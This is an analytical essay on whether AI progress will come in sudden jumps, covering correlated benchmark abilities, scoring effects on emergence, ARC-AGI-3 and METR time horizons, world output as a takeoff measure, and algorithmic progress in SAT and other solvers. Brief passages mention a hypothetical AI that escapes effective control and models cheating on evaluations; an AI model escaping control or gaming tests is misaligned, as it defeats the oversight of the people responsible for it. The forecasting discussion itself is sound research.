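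Suppose an index of AI gives equal weight to ten metrics that normally improve at the same pace. If one metric jumps ahead by ten years of progress and the others stay on trend, the index jumps by one year, too little to count as a discontinuity. One metric would have to jump by a hundred years to put the index ten years ahead. But if a shared cause moves all ten metrics ahead by ten years, the index also jumps by ten years.

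Averaging doesn't reduce the share of progress that comes from jumps. If jumps account for 14% of the progress on each metric, they also account for 14% of the progress on the index. But when the metrics jump at different times, each jump in the index is a tenth as large.

Some broad measures track the best technology available rather than an average. The record altitude for any man-made object is one example, so slower technologies don't smooth it. Grace points out that if rockets start behind other technologies, improve steadily and then overtake them, the record abruptly starts to climb faster, even though the rockets' own progress hasn't sped up. Worrying about one dangerous AI ability is similar, because mediocre progress in other abilities doesn't make that one safer.

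### One discovery that improves many skills

The argument that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm is an argument for a shared cause. AI Impacts lists three reasons people find it plausible. Intelligence evolved fairly quickly. The mental moves needed for the board game Go might be enough for a large class of intellectual work, given some way to navigate many different subjects. And deep learning, the method behind most current AI, may already be that algorithm and need only adjustment and more hardware.

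If deep learning is already the crucial algorithm, the discovery has been made and developers are probably limited by hardware. That would usually mean gradual progress, although some people expect a jump from hardware too. The discovery itself could cause a jump only if the crucial algorithm is still missing.

AI Impacts replies that jumps are rare even though many inventions were simple. That is a good answer to the claim that simple inventions cause jumps, but a weaker one to the claim that a simple and extremely general invention would cause a jump. Few inventions have improved dozens of unrelated activities at once, so there are few historical cases against which to test the second claim.

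AlphaZero, a board-game program, may have brought a jump in the number of games a single system could play. AI Impacts asks whether anyone had previously put much effort into making one system play many games. If not, the jump may have happened because the problem had been neglected. Developers now compete to make general systems, so they are less likely to overlook such an easy improvement.

A related argument is that AI may cross a "universality threshold", where a system goes from doing only the kinds of things its makers prepared it for to being able to learn almost anything, given enough time. People who imagine a weak AI as a person with a gradually shrinking handicap will expect it to become universal suddenly, when the handicap disappears.

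Christiano thinks this picture is misleading because developers choose what to sacrifice. If universality is very useful, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it, so it will appear early, in systems that are otherwise poor. He wrote in 2018 that developers could probably already build a universal system, but it would be extremely slow, and universality didn't yet matter enough to performance to justify the effort.

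Yudkowsky accepts that the first universal AI may be weak, but objects that this is no guide to how long it will stay weak. Its owners could give it far more computing power, and it could combine its new general ability with the narrow skills that machine learning already provides. A newly universal AI might be able to write computer code and play superhuman Go after a day's practice, which early humans could not do.

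Christiano's argument therefore requires that the first universal systems arrive early and that a long interval separate them from overwhelmingly powerful ones. Such an interval appears to be under way, since language models have done many kinds of work for years while developers improved them. But Yudkowsky called GPT-3's generality shallow, and someone who thinks the same of its successors will say the interval hasn't begun.

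### How closely AI's abilities are linked

Researchers can study how abilities are linked by comparing different models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI. They usually use factor analysis or principal component analysis. The latter finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. If this sum accounts for most of the variation, a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others.

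*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 language models on tests ranging from common sense to programming. It found that the largest component of the models' scores was a measure of general ability, and that the three largest components together explained about 97% of the variance. Similar analyses of newer data include Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

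| Analysis | Data | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models | nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | benchmarks created since 2023 | about 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | the WILD dataset | almost 70% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |

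In people, a single factor usually explains 40–60% of the variance in cognitive test scores, according to Krakauer. The percentages in the table aren't directly comparable, partly because a high figure is easier to reach with fewer benchmarks. With five unrelated benchmarks, the first component would still explain at least 20% of the variance, while with forty it might explain little more than 2.5%. Epoch AI's figure may also be lower because its benchmarks are more varied, including tests of vision and computer use.

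*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets the strong common factor partly as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. If developers had no tests of some important ability, none of these analyses could show whether it was independent of the others.

Two abilities can also look more closely related than they are because both have improved over time. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at almost anything. Epoch AI gives this caution about its own comparison of benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation was 0.73. Even benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, had a median correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.79 for those in the same category.

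Krakauer removed this effect by fitting a straight line to the scores on each benchmark over time and analysing how far each model scored above or below the line. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%. Most of the common factor therefore remains when models are compared with the trend for their date. With only 19 models, the exact figures are uncertain.

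These numbers also show how little averaging smooths AI's scores. If *n* benchmarks all have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation *r*, then

variance of the average / variance of one benchmark = *r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*

For five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.71, the variance of the average is about 0.77 times that of a single benchmark, so the average typically strays from its trend by about 88% as much as a single benchmark does. With no correlation, it would stray by only 45% as much. An AI index that combines many benchmarks is therefore less smooth, and so less reassuring, than an average of unrelated technologies would be.

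### Likelier jumps or broader ones

A strong common factor makes jumps rarer but broader, without making any particular ability more likely to jump. Suppose ten abilities each have a 1% chance of jumping in the next decade. If they are independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will jump, but practically no chance that all ten will. If one cause drives them all, there is a 1% chance that all ten will jump and a 99% chance that none will. The expected number of jumping abilities is one-tenth in both cases, but a jump in AI's overall ability is much more likely with the common factor.

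Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, the common factor itself, general ability, rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the computation used in training, so each doubling of computation added roughly the same amount of ability. This is evidence that progress will be smooth as long as developers keep using the same method. But some families got more ability than others from the same amount of computation, and a major new algorithm could create a family that gets far more.

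Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" one, developers work on each ability separately because customers want them all. Scores would rise together in either case, but a breakthrough would lift all of them only if the deep explanation is right. If the contingent one is right, a breakthrough in one ability would leave the others where they were, and the historical correlation between them would weaken.

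Epoch AI found a modest sign of contingency in the second component of its data, which is high for models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls this component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding by AI agents, which apparently didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. The component was only borderline significant. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries to be stronger evidence, though developers might spend this money even if the resulting skills carried over well to other work.

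Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, provide a rough test of the effect of one widely useful advance. OpenAI released the first in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. OpenAI's o1 scored about 6 points more than o1-mini, released three months earlier. At the slower rate, that gain would have taken a year, so o1 reached its score about nine months early. The advance sped up progress on a broad measure but did not move it ahead by anything close to ten years.

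It also seems to have helped some abilities more than others. In Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% after reasoning models arrived. The last figure comes from only four models, and some of the benchmarks were by then close to their maximum scores, so the decline may be partly an artifact of the data.

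Krakauer also removed the common factor from a set of five benchmarks and examined the remaining correlations. They averaged −0.24, which he interprets as specialisation hidden beneath general ability. But removing a factor that weights five benchmarks almost equally makes the remainders nearly cancel, which by itself produces an average of about −0.25. The differences between pairs are better evidence. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at +0.59, while school arithmetic and graduate-level science correlated at −0.80. A new method of reasoning could therefore produce a jump in both difficult mathematics and science while barely affecting easier work.

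### Uneven skills

Even closely linked abilities of an AI system can be at very different levels by human standards. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the report, describes the performance of leading systems as "jagged": they reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. VentureBeat (2026) quotes Stanford researchers who found that such systems still couldn't reliably tell the time. Meanwhile, Epoch AI let models work for weeks on rebuilding real computer programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long, and the best model scored 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

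This is consistent with the evidence for a common factor, which comes from differences between models. If every model is bad at reading clocks, that weakness doesn't create differences between them, so the common factor can be strong even if the models share gaps.

Another argument that AI will jump starts from such gaps. To replace a person completely, a system has to be good enough at every part of the job. By the time its weakest skill is adequate, its strongest may be far better than the person's. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough for general use. Cycling could suddenly become safer when these cars became common.

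Suppose a job requires two skills, AI's ability in each doubles every year, and AI is five years further ahead in one than in the other. When the weaker skill reaches human level, the stronger will be 32 times as good as a person's. If employers can use AI only to replace a worker completely, they will gain that 32-fold advantage all at once, although neither skill has jumped.

AI Impacts replies that employers usually don't have to replace a person all at once. Drivers already let computers choose their routes, so self-driving cars won't bring a sudden improvement in navigation. A mathematician can likewise use an AI that is excellent at proofs, even if she has to read the clock herself. The more easily people can divide a job between themselves and AI, the sooner they benefit from AI's strongest skills, and the less they gain when AI can finally do the whole job.

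Some strengths are hard to use without others. AI Impacts concedes that a human driver can't use a computer's very fast reactions if the computer can't drive safely. Many jobs may present a similar difficulty if a person has to check each step before the AI can continue. The AI's speed would then be of little use until its judgement was good enough for people to stop checking.

AI Impacts also replies that the same thing should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are common, but large jumps are rare. The finished 2020 count weakens this reply, because three of its ten events fit the pattern. The first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight and the first intercontinental missile each brought a much faster technology across the ocean once it could span the distance, so the gain in speed came all at once. AI Impacts had said it would take the uneven-skills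 argument more seriously if it found it had missed a pattern of such jumps elsewhere.

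## Which measure of capability is used

The record for crossing the Atlantic jumped even though aircraft were improving steadily, so whether progress looked sudden depended on what people measured. The same is true of AI, whose progress people measure by test scores, the length of the tasks it can finish, or its effect on the economy.

### When a second quantity has to be high enough

The Wright Flyer could reach about 30 miles an hour in 1903, a speed the fastest ocean liners averaged by about 1909. Grace calculates that if it had also had the roughly 1,600-mile range needed to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend in ships. Alcock and Brown flew across in about 16 hours in 1919, roughly four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aircraft had improved faster than ships since 1903, so the lead had grown from six years to centuries.

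A ballistic missile has to be fast to travel far, because it is unpowered for most of its flight and its range depends on its speed when the engine stops. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed *v* travels a distance *R* = *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its average speed over the ground is √(*gR*/2), or about 8,000 miles an hour for the shortest Atlantic crossing. That speed alone was enough for a jump of hundreds of years in the 1950s. The missile of 1957 was even faster, at about 11,000 miles an hour, and cut the time from Moscow to New York from 14 hours to 24 minutes.

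Grace adds that the threshold alone doesn't guarantee a jump. If rockets had improved only as fast as aeroplanes, missiles would have reached the necessary range much later, or aeroplanes would have reached missile speeds earlier. A jump requires a new technology to improve faster than the one that holds the record, while something else keeps the new technology from competing.

One could measure AI capability by the number of research papers that AI produces without human help. AI could improve at mathematics and programming for years without adding to that number if it still lost track of any project that lasted a month. Once it could keep track, its first papers would benefit from all those years of improvement. Someone could predict this jump by measuring both AI's technical skills and the length of project it can handle, but not by counting papers alone.

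AI Impacts discusses three general arguments of this kind. One is that a new technology may "start high" on measures that didn't exist before. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, for instance, and its builders didn't have to start with a tiny one and work up to that width. AGI would be an unusually new kind of thing, so it might start high on many measures, including important ones. The reply, as with the Wright Flyer, is that an important gain should also show up on some older and broader measure. AI Impacts adds that humans are an example of general intelligence that falls well short of the ideal.

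Another argument is that steady technical progress can cross a threshold of usefulness, as when a boat becomes just good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts answers by imagining that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 metres a second, when manufacturers can so far manage only 100. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. Bullet speed might jump, but the new gun would cost so much more that its usefulness per dollar would hardly change. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since they brought a huge jump in explosive power per unit of weight but no obvious jump in cost-effectiveness.

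The example assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is. AI developers don't know what level of ability would let a system run a company or outwit its operators, so they can't be sure they will use the gain in advance. The argument helps explain why the commercial value of ordinary products changes smoothly, but it is a weaker reason to rule out a surprise.

The third argument is that humans set a threshold. An AI may go from being worth little to being worth a great deal when it improves from slightly worse than the people it competes with to slightly better. AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill, and that AI will overtake them at different tasks at different times. If people's skill at some job follows a bell curve and AI improves by one standard deviation a year, it would go from beating 16% of people to beating 84% in two years, which is quick but not a jump.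 If AI improved by one standard deviation a month, the same change would take two months. Whether the reply holds therefore depends on how wide the range of human skill is compared with the pace of AI progress, and AI Impacts says it would reconsider if the range turned out to be very narrow.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

The way a test awards credit can also turn steady progress into a sudden rise, as in the earlier case of a job that one mistake ruins. The table shows this effect for tasks of 20 and 200 steps when a system's error rate per step halves every year.

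| Year | Errors per step | 20-step tasks finished | 200-step tasks finished | Length finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12% | 0% | 7 steps |
| 1 | 5% | 36% | 0% | 14 steps |
| 2 | 2.5% | 60% | 1% | 27 steps |
| 3 | 1.25% | 78% | 8% | 55 steps |
| 4 | 0.6% | 88% | 29% | 111 steps |
| 5 | 0.3% | 94% | 53% | 221 steps |

Progress is equally steady in every column, but it doesn't look that way. On the 20-step test the system seems to be slowing down by year 4, while on the 200-step test it seems to have only just started improving. If a forecaster drew a straight line through the first four scores on the longer test, the next score would be more than six years ahead of it. The values in the last column double every year.

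Researchers argued about this effect under the name of emergence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. The paper collected many tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain scale, then improved sharply. This suggested that the next, larger model might gain abilities that nobody could have predicted from the last one.

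Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring caused much of the sharpness. If an arithmetic answer earns credit only when every digit is right, the score behaves like the 200-step column. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden rise became gradual. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

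*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by their size. On some tests, performance stayed at chance until text prediction reached a certain quality and then improved, even with a smooth scoring rule. All-or-nothing scoring therefore seems to explain many of the sudden rises, but not all.

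Partial credit is better for forecasting because it shows progress before an AI can complete any task. All-or-nothing credit is often closer to what users want, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. A jump that disappears under partial credit can be real for anyone who needs the finished answer, though researchers may be able to predict it.

### Which tasks go into the test

Even with fair scoring, the shape of the curve depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose AI's ability rises by one unit a year. If all the tasks on a test fall within one unit of difficulty, the score goes from 0% to 100% in a year. If they are spread evenly over ten units, it rises by ten percentage points a year for a decade. Designers usually want tasks that people can do but current AI can't, so scores tend to stay near zero for a while and then climb quickly. Once they reach the top,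 the test can't measure further progress. Epoch AI notes that when OpenAI's o1 came out, some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks were completely saturated, while GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, was not.

Test scores can also jump without a comparable jump in ability if developers find a shortcut to raising them. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 argues that a benchmark measures the simplest way to improve scores on it, which may have little to do with the ability it is named for.

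Researchers' habits can also hide a jump. Ryan Greenblatt's *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* gives the example of batch normalisation, a method of keeping the signals inside a neural network in a manageable range. It was a relatively large advance, and removing it would badly hurt later systems. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record error rate on ImageNet, an image recognition test, only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt suspects that the researchers stopped tuning their system once they had beaten the record. If others do the same, progress on benchmarks will be smooth even when some discoveries are large.

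Greenblatt concludes that smooth benchmarks may be a poor guide to a future in which far more money is at stake and researchers have different incentives. One commenter replied that he expected similar incentives before AGI, with many people working hard for tiny improvements on whatever they were trying to maximise. Another thought that small record-breaking steps fill in the curve without making a jump just before AGI any less likely. Greenblatt notes that residual networks, another advance in image recognition, are an exception and seem to have beaten the old record easily and by a wide margin.

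### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, shows several of these effects at once. It consists of small puzzle games played on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve every game, but the best AI model at release scored 0.50%. The models that followed in spring scored no higher. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

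The record on ARC-AGI-3 then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that model on 24 July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% under the same standard conditions and 99.9% with a different setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but did not claim that it was AGI.

Whether Astra's 62.7% was a jump depends on whether progress is measured in percentage points or odds. From March to July the record rose by about 7.4 percentage points a month. At that rate it would have reached about 40% by 3 September, so Astra was three months ahead of the trend. But percentages have a ceiling, so a common alternative is to use odds, the credit a model earned divided by the credit it missed. The odds roughly tripled each month from March to July. At that rate they would have grown 4.5-fold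 between the July record and Astra's result, but they grew 3.9-fold, which puts Astra slightly behind the trend.

Neither trend is very reliable, since each rests on two points. A forecast made in spring would have been even less reliable because the best score wasn't rising at all. At that rate, the score would have stayed near zero indefinitely, and Opus 5 would count as infinitely far ahead of the trend. Over the same months, the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed near its trend.

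The scoring rule seems an obvious possible cause of the rise in scores. For each level, ARC-AGI-3 divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1% for that level, and one that takes twice as many gets 25%. Halving the number of actions quadruples the score until the AI gets close to the human level. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this penalises unguided exploration especially heavily. If the scores reflected efficiency alone, the rise from 30% to 63% would mean a drop from 1.8 times the human number of actions to 1.3 times.

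That probably isn't the main explanation, though. ARC Prize had expected AI to solve games clumsily at first and then become more efficient. Instead it found that a leading model tends either to misunderstand a game or to play about as efficiently as people do once it works out the rules. Most of the rise presumably came from finishing more levels, and changing the formula wouldn't undo that.

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness uses features, designed by OpenAI for its own models, that preserve Astra's private reasoning between moves and summarise long histories. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". In the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending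 on the effort setting.

OpenAI had already shown that such choices can change a score substantially. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the original setup and 38.3% with the two settings enabled. The original harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning and, in long games, its earliest actions, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet responded that a harness made for the benchmark was not allowed, but general settings available to every customer were fair.

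Comparing scores from different test conditions can create an apparent jump or exaggerate a real one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The comparable rise on that harness is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. Sol's 38.3% isn't a clean comparison for the 99.9% either, because it came from the public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones on which ARC Prize tested Astra.

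Scores may also depend on preparation for the test. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models were trained heavily on material resembling its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. A Gemini model, for example, used the benchmarks' numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games less like the public ones. This makes memorisation harder, but developers can still train on puzzle games in general. Gains from preparation can be narrow. In the foundation's early tests, a harness built by outside researchers raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0.0% on another.

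### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), avoids the problem of a maximum score by expressing ability as a length of time. METR has skilled people attempt a range of tasks, mostly in software, to estimate how long each one takes them. It then fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. For OpenAI's o3, this was about 110 minutes.

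An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, but the AI itself may not take two hours, and its chance of success differs from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern doesn't fit the model of independent mistakes in the table above. Some tasks seem to need an ability that the AI either has or lacks, and the smooth trend comes from averaging over many such tasks.

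The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year at the first rate and about 17-fold at the second, a large change of pace that was spread over a series of models.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or more, so if a model can do most of them, there is little evidence about the task length at which its success rate falls to half. The estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting errors in them might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out no change or a reduction of up to 60%. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR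 (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

If horizons double every 89 days, a 30% error equals about six weeks of progress and a 60% error about four months. Errors of that size would hardly matter when looking for a jump equal to ten years of progress. The limit on the length of the test tasks matters more, because it can hide such a jump. If the best model had a horizon of 12 hours and the next one could do tasks that take a person a year, METR's present tests could show only that the new model's horizon was longer than they can measure.

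Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR (2026) found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly. At 89 days per doubling, the visual tasks lag by about 16 to 19 months. A job that requires both skills could therefore behave like the Atlantic crossing.

### World output

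Christiano judges takeoff by world output because his claim is about AI's effects on the world. Output has advantages over any benchmark because it has no maximum, it counts every use that people pay for, and a developer can't raise it much by training on the right puzzles. AI Impacts' gun example also gives a reason to expect economic value to grow more smoothly than technical performance.

Kokotajlo objects that measuring output can miss what matters most, which for him is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both faster economic growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. To speed up the world economy, AI may have to become cheaper than human workers, and companies may have to design robots and build factories. A single system that cost a million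 dollars a day to run would be too expensive for that, but might be enough to guide a political faction to power. Governments might also keep their best AI for themselves, so that its abilities never showed up in economic growth.

Kokotajlo describes two futures that Christiano's test would misclassify. In one, weaker AI brings years of profitable products and public alarm, but companies take so long to put it to use that growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without a period near 30%. The test would count this as fast, although people had plenty of warning. In the other, a government gathers most of the available computing power and suddenly creates a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon escapes effective control, but the test would count this as slow because the AI is so expensive that output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Kokotajlo would rather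 ask directly whether small failures warn people before large ones happen, whether people take the risk seriously, and whether several projects are still close to the front.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, yet world output didn't clearly accelerate until much later. A commenter replied that the acceleration was already visible in Europe. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, a rate that would have multiplied a population about 4,000-fold if sustained from 5000 BC to AD 1000. From 1500 to 1700 it grew by about 0.39% a year. The commenter suggested looking at individual countries, partly because the figures for the whole world are so uncertain. Kokotajlo agreed that growth in the most advanced countries was a better measure, since growth should speed up there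 first, and came to see the example as weaker support for his view. He thought the share prices of AI companies would be better still, because investors can react to the earnings they expect from AI before those earnings arrive.

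## Software and game-playing programs as a closer comparison

Algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that computers follow to solve problems, are a closer comparison to AI than physical objects such as bridges and ships. Like AI, an algorithm can improve through an idea alone, costs almost nothing to copy and runs on hardware that gets faster every year. There are also decades of records for programs that play chess, plan production and solve logical puzzles.

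Improving hardware makes these records harder to interpret. If this year's chess program beats last year's, its programmers may have had better ideas or may only have used a faster computer.

### Old programs on new machines

Researchers can separate the two causes by running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) describes such a test for the Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of conditions on statements that can each be true or false. The task is to find a combination of true and false statements that meets every condition, or to show that none exists. For example, a host wants to invite Ann or Ben, won't invite Ben without Carla, and won't invite Ann and Carla together. Inviting Ann alone works. Three guests allow only eight combinations, but a hundred allow about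 10³⁰, so a program needs a better method than trying them all. Engineers use such programs, called SAT solvers, to check computer chip designs.

The experiment used three solvers from 1996 to 2003, three from 2016 to 2019, a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. These are the average numbers solved:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
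| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. Switching to the new computer added 27 solved problems with the old solvers and 97 with the new ones. About half of the total improvement of 138 problems appeared only when new software ran on new hardware, so that half can't be divided between algorithms and hardware. Counting solved problems may exaggerate this effect, because a program gains most when many problems are slightly too hard for it.

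The contest was also closer than the averages suggest. If each team gets credit for every problem that at least one of its solvers solved, both teams score 124. MapleSat19, which had won a major solver competition in 2019, solved only 77 problems on the old computer, while a solver from 2003 solved 93 on the new one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it to modern machines.

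### Smooth averages and sudden solutions

Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) surveyed Boolean satisfiability, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. She found that better algorithms contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware, and that progress was fairly smooth from year to year. Some of her data came from people who wanted to show off fast progress, so she treated many of the rates as optimistic. AI Impacts cautions that nobody has updated her findings since 2013, which matters most for machine learning.

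Overcoming Bias' *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* suggests that algorithms improve about as fast as hardware because programmers always have plenty of ideas but can't explore most of them until computers are fast enough. Algorithmic progress would then be smooth partly because hardware progress is smooth. This explanation predicts that algorithms for parallel processors should keep improving as fast as before, because parallel hardware has kept improving while gains in single-processor speed have slowed.

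Grace's SAT figures come from competitions in 2007, 2009 and 2011. She compared the best times on 189 practical or hand-made problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions. The average problem took 35% less time after two years, or about 19% less per year. But some problems took about as long as before, some were solved almost instantly, and a few took two to ten times longer. Progress was faster between 2009 and 2011 than in the previous two years, though the organisers had changed their computers by then.

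Older records show much larger leaps on single problems. One problem that a 1994 solver couldn't finish in 3,000 seconds took 0.21 seconds in 1996, at least a 14,000-fold improvement. If solving time fell by 19% a year, an improvement that large would take 45 years. However, João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, picked these problems to illustrate fast progress, and it is unclear how much of the gain came from faster computers.

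New algorithms helped. Solvers of the early 1990s guessed whether a statement was true, followed the consequences and backed up when they reached a contradiction. Later solvers also worked out what had caused the contradiction and added it as a new condition, so they didn't repeat the mistake. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has written programs in a uniform style for both methods. On the 2019 computer, Fichte and colleagues found that his version of the older method solved 4 of the 200 problems and his version of the newer one solved 98. When they added a program that simplifies each problem first, the two versions solved 45 and 104. The change combined several techniques that arrived over about five years, although SAT researchers call it a revolution.

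In mixed-integer programming, which means finding the best plan when some quantities, such as the number of lorries to send, must be whole numbers, the measured pace of progress depends heavily on the test. In a test of successive versions of one commercial solver, CPLEX, on 1,852 problems, Grace found that speed had roughly doubled every year between 1991 and 2007. Some versions brought more than five times as much progress as others. Thorsten Koch and colleagues, in *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*, estimated that algorithms had become about 50 times faster over the two decades and hardware about 20 times faster. A 50-fold gain over 20 years is only 22% a year, whereas doubling every year would have given a millionfold gain. The two tests used different problems and mostly different years. Koch and colleagues also warn that their average considerably understates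 progress, because it can't include problems that the old solvers would never have finished.

The largest number anyone had factored appears to have grown steadily, from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222, or roughly 5.5 digits a year. People achieved this partly by using more computation. The computing work behind each record had grown about ten-thousandfold since 1990.

### Single algorithms improve in steps

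A working solver combines many algorithms, and a test averages its speed over many problems. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, looked at algorithms one at a time. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to assemble 113 families, each containing the successive algorithms for one problem. They compared how the number of steps each algorithm needs in the worst case grows with problem size, *n*, rather than timing programs.

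One family of algorithms finds the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest total, a task that arises in genetics. For a list of *n* numbers, the obvious method takes about *n*³ steps and the best takes about *n*. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillionfold gain, while hardware became about 30,000 times faster over 30 years, according to Computing Community Consortium (2024). For a list of a thousand numbers, the gain is a millionfold.

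Most families did far less well. Nearly half hardly improved at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The results for the rest depended heavily on the size of the problem:

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

These yearly rates average a few large improvements over long periods. After its first algorithm, the average family had only 1.44 improvements, so its graph is a flat line with one or two jumps. For the problem of finding the most efficient way to arrange data for searching, both improvements came in 1971. Knuth replaced an exponential-time method with one that takes about *n*³ steps, and later that year two others cut this to about *n* log *n*. Sherry and Thompson contrast this pattern with hardware, which improved smoothly.

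Such a step can't sensibly be measured in years of earlier progress, because a flat trend never reaches the new level. It can be enormous compared with hardware progress. Going from *n*² steps to *n* on a list of a million numbers cuts the work by a factor of a million, which equals about 40 years of hardware progress at the pace above.

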